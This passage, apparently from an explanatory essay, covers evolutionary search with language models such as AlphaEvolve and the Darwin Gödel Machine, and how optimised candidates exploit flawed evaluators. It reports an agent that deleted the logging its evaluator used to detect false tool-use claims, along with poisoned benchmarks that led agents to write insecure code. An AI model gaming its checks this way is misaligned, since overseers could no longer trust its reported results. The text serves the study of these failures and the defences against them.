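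It is less clear which mechanism produced the improvement. The researchers removed each in turn, but ran each version only once and with a different language model from the main comparison. The combined score, based on win rate and winning margin, was 0.521 for the full method, 0.450 without the added champions and 0.385 without the longer tests. Removing all three mechanisms gave 0.432, which is better than removing the longer tests alone. Three runs of the full method with that model had a standard deviation of 0.108, so most of these gaps could be chance. The main comparison also gave each system the same number of rounds, but FAMOU's longer tests used more computing.

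### Scores that someone has corrupted

Designers use evolving opponents to expose a candidate's weaknesses. An outside attacker instead changes the score so that the search produces something the designer does not want. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that corrupted benchmarks could lead some self-modifying coding agents, including an altered version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, to write insecure code on later, ordinary tasks. They also found that further evolution on clean benchmarks often did not remove the fault.

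Accidental and deliberate errors can have the same effect on selection, but they call for different checks. Testing a varied sample of candidates has some chance of finding an accidental error, because nobody chose where it falls. An attacker can choose an error that the usual sample misses, such as the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' proof, which is unlikely to arise by accident.

Correcting the score may not be enough either. Under the corrected score, an unwanted trait disappears only if it lowers that score or is lost by chance as the population changes. If the corrected score does not measure security, for example, an insecure program can score as well as a secure one. It is safer to rerun the search from a population saved before the corruption, if there is one.

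One safeguard is to record who wrote each part of the evaluator, who has changed it since, and where the test data came from. A digital fingerprint of the approved version lets the user confirm that a run used that version. This guards against tampering after approval, but not against an honest author's mistake or a trusted source that was corrupt.

Independent tests can catch both kinds of error. Someone other than the score's author writes them, ideally from different data, and the search never selects on them. They have to measure what the designer cares about, including things the score leaves out. If a designer reruns the search until the final design passes, the tests are no longer independent, because they have become part of the selection procedure, and the search can start to exploit their errors too.

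## Evolutionary search with language models

In the capture-the-flag search, a language model wrote the altered candidates. Google's AlphaEvolve applies this method to any problem whose solutions a program can score. The fitness function still determines which candidates survive, but the model's prior knowledge strongly affects which candidates it proposes. This knowledge also lets the search find exploits that random changes would almost never produce.

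### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. Select some of the better-scoring programs as parents.
2. Put them in a prompt and ask a language model for altered versions.
3. Run each new program and let the evaluator score it.
4. Add the high scorers to the pool of possible parents.

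Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Most involved finding an object with some extreme property, such as the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. In eleven dimensions, for example, it raised the best known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

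A call to a language model takes far longer than testing one arrangement of spheres, so for most problems the team evolved programs that search for good arrangements. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best arrangement found so far, so one call to the model can lead to millions of tests. The program's score is the quality of the resulting arrangement.

This makes a program's score depend on when it appears. A program that makes large, rough changes may do well early but achieve nothing once the arrangement is nearly perfect. Programs that make fine adjustments then take over, although the evaluator has not changed.

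### What informed variation changes

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it. A language model can use ideas from the parent programs, its training data and the user's advice to rewrite a whole function so that it still runs. FunSearch evolved functions of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small models. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

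Informed variation can also cross gaps that would stop a blind search. On the twenty-bit trap function, flipping bits would take about three trillion years to turn all zeros into all ones. A model that can read the scoring rule could write twenty ones on its first attempt. Similarly, Georgiev and colleagues report that for several classical inequalities where the best function is a known curve, AlphaEvolve proposed the right kind of curve within two rounds because the model recognised the formula.

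Searching among programs also favours arrangements with simple patterns, because they have short descriptions in code, while an irregular arrangement may need a long list of coordinates. This bias helps when the best solution is regular. When it was not, the team relied on evolved search programs, which can produce irregular objects.

The choice of model also affects the results. On one problem about overlapping functions, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but each call cost so much less that it beat the published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheaper one, possibly because the weaker model added variety.

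### The evaluator's part

Georgiev and colleagues call the evaluator a critical component and found that two evaluators with the same best solution could give very different searches. One of their problems asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius, each touching all the others. Counting the pairs that touch would be an obvious score, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wide one. The team instead minimised

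Σ(2 − *d*)²

where *d* is the distance between the centre lines of two cylinders of radius 1. The sum is zero only when every pair touches, and it falls gradually as the cylinders approach that state. AlphaEvolve reduced it to around 10⁻²³ in two hours. Earlier researchers had needed one to four months of processor time per solution. With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the sum below 0.003, which suggests that seven may be the maximum.

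With this formula, small numerical errors can make nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch. The team guarded against this by requiring all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

Some evaluators lead the search to solutions that are valid but useless. One search tried to disprove Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about networks. Every completely uniform network satisfies the inequality with equality, so it scores as well as any known network but provides no evidence about whether the conjecture is false. The researchers added a penalty for nearly uniform networks, but still found no counterexample.

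### A condition checked only at sampled points

Many mathematical conditions must hold at infinitely many points, but a program can directly check only some of those points. Georgiev and colleagues identify this as a source of exploits and give the example of requiring a function to be positive.

A small case shows how such an exploit works. Suppose that a function *f* must never be negative between 0 and 1, and that the evaluator rewards a low average value. The best valid function is zero everywhere. But suppose that the evaluator checks the condition only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The search can then submit

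*f*(*x*) = −*A* sin²(10π*x*)

This function is zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere between them. Its average is −*A*/2, so the score improves without limit as *A* grows. Checking a hundred times as many evenly spaced points doesn't prevent this, because the search can replace 10 with 1,000.

Random points are harder to avoid but still leave gaps. A function that is negative on 0.1 per cent of the interval passes a test at 1,000 random points about 37 per cent of the time. A search that submits thousands of candidates will probably get such a function through the test.

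If there is a limit on how fast the function can change, checking it at separate points can show that it is never negative between them. Suppose *f* can change by at most 10 per unit of *x* and the evaluator checks points 0.001 apart. Every point is then within 0.0005 of a checked one, so the function can fall at most 0.005 below the nearest checked value. If the evaluator requires at least 0.005 at every checked point, *f* cannot be negative anywhere.

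The project's first problem led to a related exploit. AlphaEvolve could submit any function, and the evaluator estimated areas under curves by numerical integration, which uses a finite number of points. A spike one millionth wide can then count as if it were a hundredth wide, which overstates its area by a factor of 10,000. AlphaEvolve eventually found highly irregular functions that exploited the integration method and got impossibly high scores. Mathematicians had already proved that no function could score above 0.411, so the error was easy to recognise.

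The team says it would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, because that approach worked on similar problems. The step heights then determine the areas exactly. For another problem, the team compared a fast but exploitable evaluator that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions.

Results that are correct in every tested case can still lead to a wrong conclusion. One problem about sums and products called for a construction that works as the numbers grow without limit. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets slightly better than the standard construction. The mathematicians concluded that the advantage came from testing at small sizes and would vanish in the limit. A billion is small here because the relevant quantity grows with the logarithm of a logarithm.

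### Exploits in everyday use

Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes from people who had one to share, whereas *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed a fixed group of eleven mathematicians. The mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers interviewed them and studied their messages and experiment records.

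Accounts of AlphaEvolve describe exploits as a frequent failure pattern. One mathematician reported a program that defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but here the evaluator relied on a length that the program itself had defined. Copying the output into an ordinary list before measuring it would block this exploit.

Another user found that runs that seemed to be going well were often exploiting the score. Users usually started with short runs, looked at pictures of the results and revised the evaluator before starting a run of several days. The study does not report how many experiments contained exploits, and its authors work for the company that built the system. But they had little reason to exaggerate this fault, so their account is good evidence that exploits are routine when using the system.

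### Three documented failures

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loop to coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. Each agent rewrites its own code, and an archive keeps the new versions as possible parents. In the main experiment, the agents' success rate on a benchmark of software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

In a separate experiment, researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. Agents could earn one point for using the tool correctly and one for making no false claim. The evaluator detected false claims by looking for special markers in the agent's log, and the researchers told the agents not to change those markers. One variant got a perfect score of 2 after removing the logging that produced the markers, which left the evaluator unable to detect false claims.

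The next failure occurred in a cache eviction task. A cache is a small, fast store of data, and an eviction rule decides what to discard when the cache is full. Evolutionary runs on this task reached a score of 95.6 because the evaluator did not check the length of the output. As a simpler example, suppose a program has to answer 100 questions, but the evaluator averages the scores of only the answers it receives. A program that answers one easy question can then score 100 per cent.

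In the last case, a variant of the Harmony Harness scored 100 on 30 security tasks while writing insecure code. A harness is the code around a language model that gives it tools and instructions. Even if the tasks had no flaws, a program that writes insecure code 9.5 per cent of the time would pass 30 independent tests about once in 20 attempts. Adding more tasks does not help if they all miss the same weakness.

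The first two failures happened for the same reason as the redefined list. The evaluator relied on something the candidate produced without checking that it was complete and genuine. The security failure is different because genuine tests can still miss the fault.

### Optimised and held-out scores

An evolved design can also perform disappointingly without any obvious exploit. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A single run started from an existing type called an attention probe and generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

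The search selected on validation error, measured on data that the probes had not trained on. The researchers also measured test error on separate data. Validation error fell sharply early in the run, and they believe that part of this fall came from luck. A probe's performance depends partly on its random initial weights, and some initial weights happen to give lower validation error than others.

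With about 2,500 designs, selection can easily favour one that scored well by chance, as it can with noisy burner readings. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by training each design several times, but the gains on test data were still smaller than those on validation data.

The detailed test results show where the gains were. This comparison used probes that the researchers had retrained on their final training set.

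| Test error | Attention probe | Early evolved probe | Final evolved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 10.0% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks missed | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Weighted overall error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |

The score included attacks in long and short prompts but left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The final probe missed almost five times as many known jailbreaks as the original probe, but it was better at detecting newly generated ones. Omitted measures can therefore get worse, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but they do not always do so.

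The improvement on long prompts was also not measured fully independently, because the validation score included some long prompts, which the researchers otherwise kept for evaluation. They doubt this distorted the results much, since the evolved probes also performed well on a different model and different data.

In a related project, AlphaEvolve optimised the instructions for generating jailbreaks. In early runs, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server. The evaluator counted missing responses as successes, so the researchers changed it to count them as failures.

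### How well the defences worked

Zhang and colleagues hid the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluation code from its agents during self-modification to discourage exploits. One variant still got past the checks by changing the log that the hidden code read. Keeping the log in a separate process that the agents could not edit would have blocked that route.

Hiding information can also make a legitimate search harder. To make a problem about prime numbers more difficult, Georgiev and colleagues concealed its name and scoring rule. AlphaEvolve reached 0.938, while nineteenth-century mathematicians had exceeded 0.992 with the same general method. AlphaEvolve did identify a well-known function from number theory as relevant, which suggests that a capable model can guess part of a hidden objective.

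Held-out tests of the Gemini probes revealed that the validation scores were partly due to luck and that missed jailbreaks had risen, but they did not stop the search from selecting the affected probes. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with short runs, taking several extra measurements that the search does not optimise, and repairing the evaluator before a longer run. Each round of repairs makes the held-out test less independent.

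Separate objectives stop the search from offsetting failure on one measure with success on another. Kramár and colleagues weighted several error rates and used only the largest weighted rate as the score, so reducing any of the others did not improve it. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 40 for false alarms on long prompts, 6.7 for false alarms on harmless security questions and 4 for missed attacks. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as missing 5 per cent of attacks. This method protects only the measures included in the score, which did not cover jailbreaks.

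Bäuerle and colleagues' system includes an agent that reads the evaluator before a run and looks for known weaknesses. They found that it caught common exploits effectively, but new ones still often appeared during runs. This is about what one would expect, since the agent worked from a list of patterns the developers had already seen.

Another defence is to have an agent inspect each high-scoring candidate before it can become a parent. This could catch an exploit that nobody foresaw and stop it from spreading. But the inspector has to be very reliable. Suppose 1 per cent of 2,500 candidates contain an exploit and the inspector catches nine out of ten. On average 2.5 get through, and the chance that at least one does is 93 per cent. If that candidate has the highest score, its descendants can soon fill the population. Later candidates will also tend to contain the kinds of exploit that the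 inspector misses, because those are the ones that survive.

In mathematics, a proof sometimes provides a much stronger defence. For one construction in three dimensions, a second AI system derived a formula for its size, and a third turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions, the argument was too difficult for the automated prover, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Most engineering goals, including secure code in general, have no complete formal definition, so a solution can't be proved to meet them.

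### How much the objective explains

Runs in which the team changed only the advice to the model are the clearest evidence that the objective does not fully determine what the search converges to. The evaluator scored candidates the same way with or without the advice.

| Problem | Result without advice | Advice | Result with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence of plus and minus signs with a balance property | 200 | Try sequences with a multiplicative pattern | 380 |
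| Smallest ratio for a set whose differences cover a range | No improvement on 2.6571 | Code for a known construction | 2.6390 |

For the first problem, the longest possible sequence has 1,160 signs, so even the better run ended far from the optimum.

Another problem was to find a small set of points in a finite plane with *q*² points. Without advice, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points proportional to *q* log *q*. The team then told it in one sentence that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, and it eventually found several ways to do so. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this increased the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million.

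The Gemini probes are evidence on the other side. Both evolved designs that Kramár and colleagues selected react to the strongest signal in a prompt instead of an average, the same basic idea as in a probe the researchers had already invented. Their best hand-designed probes and the final evolved one also performed almost equally well. When the researchers resampled their results, the hand-designed probe they had chosen for further work beat the evolved one 51 per cent of the time. As with Zingg and colleagues' aerofoils, different searches for similar goals reached nearly the same performance.

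A study published in October 2026 tested the evolutionary part of the loop more directly by comparing evolutionary search with independent sampling. In independent sampling, the model answers the same request many times without seeing earlier programs, and the evaluator picks the best answer. The study found that this often matches evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

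On those problems, repeated selection evidently adds little. If one answer in 200 reaches the target, 600 independent answers have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. Each request for an independent answer is also short, while an evolutionary prompt must include parent programs that may be hundreds of lines long.

Evolution should help more when a solution needs several ideas that build on each other. Suppose it needs three, and the model has a 1 in 50 chance of adding the right one at each attempt. A single answer would contain all three about once in 125,000 attempts, while a search that keeps each correct idea would need about 150 attempts on average. Claims for an evolutionary system are therefore hard to assess without comparing it with independent sampling using the same model and number of tokens.

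The result means evolution deserves less credit, but the objective is no less important, because the evaluator still picks the winner from the independent answers. If the evaluator doesn't check the output's length, the highest-scoring of 600 independent answers can exploit that just as an evolved answer can.

### Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less?

In AlphaEvolve, the language model writes the candidates. An evolution strategy can instead treat the model's own weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, as the candidate. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models this way in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, using a population of only 30 copies of the model, each with a small random change to every weight.

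The researchers compared this with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Users often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's answers.

To test for exploits, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to give concise answers, scoring each answer only by how close its length was to that of the shortest correct answer. When the penalty was absent or weak, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced a few meaningless symbols, which scored well because of their length. The researchers did not see this in any run of the evolution strategy, which used no such penalty.

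With a stronger penalty, GRPO avoided the meaningless symbols as well. Its average score was then 0.881, with a standard deviation of 0.062 between runs, compared with 0.889 and 0.004 for the evolution strategy. The methods differed more in how far their answers had moved from the original model's (1.384 for GRPO and 0.274 for the evolution strategy).

A plausible reason for the difference is that an evolution strategy climbs a smoothed objective, which hides narrow exploits, whereas GRPO samples varied answers from one set of weights and can reinforce a rare answer that happens to score well. But some exploits in language models may well be broad enough to survive the smoothing, such as a tendency to give short answers whether or not they are correct.

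The test also covers only one simple score on one model. Because a wrong word of the right length would score as well as a correct one, the absence of meaningless symbols does not show that the evolution strategy optimized for the intended goal. A stronger test would use scores with several known flaws, tune both methods equally well and measure correctness separately.

Evolution strategies may change models more than the conciseness result suggests. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that an evolution strategy came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning with similar compute, but the model lost much more of its earlier ability than it did with GRPO. The changes to the weights were also far larger and affected more of them. The study did not test whether models exploited the score, so it doesn't contradict the conciseness result. But a designer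 who chose an evolution strategy to avoid exploits would also need to test abilities that the score doesn't measure.
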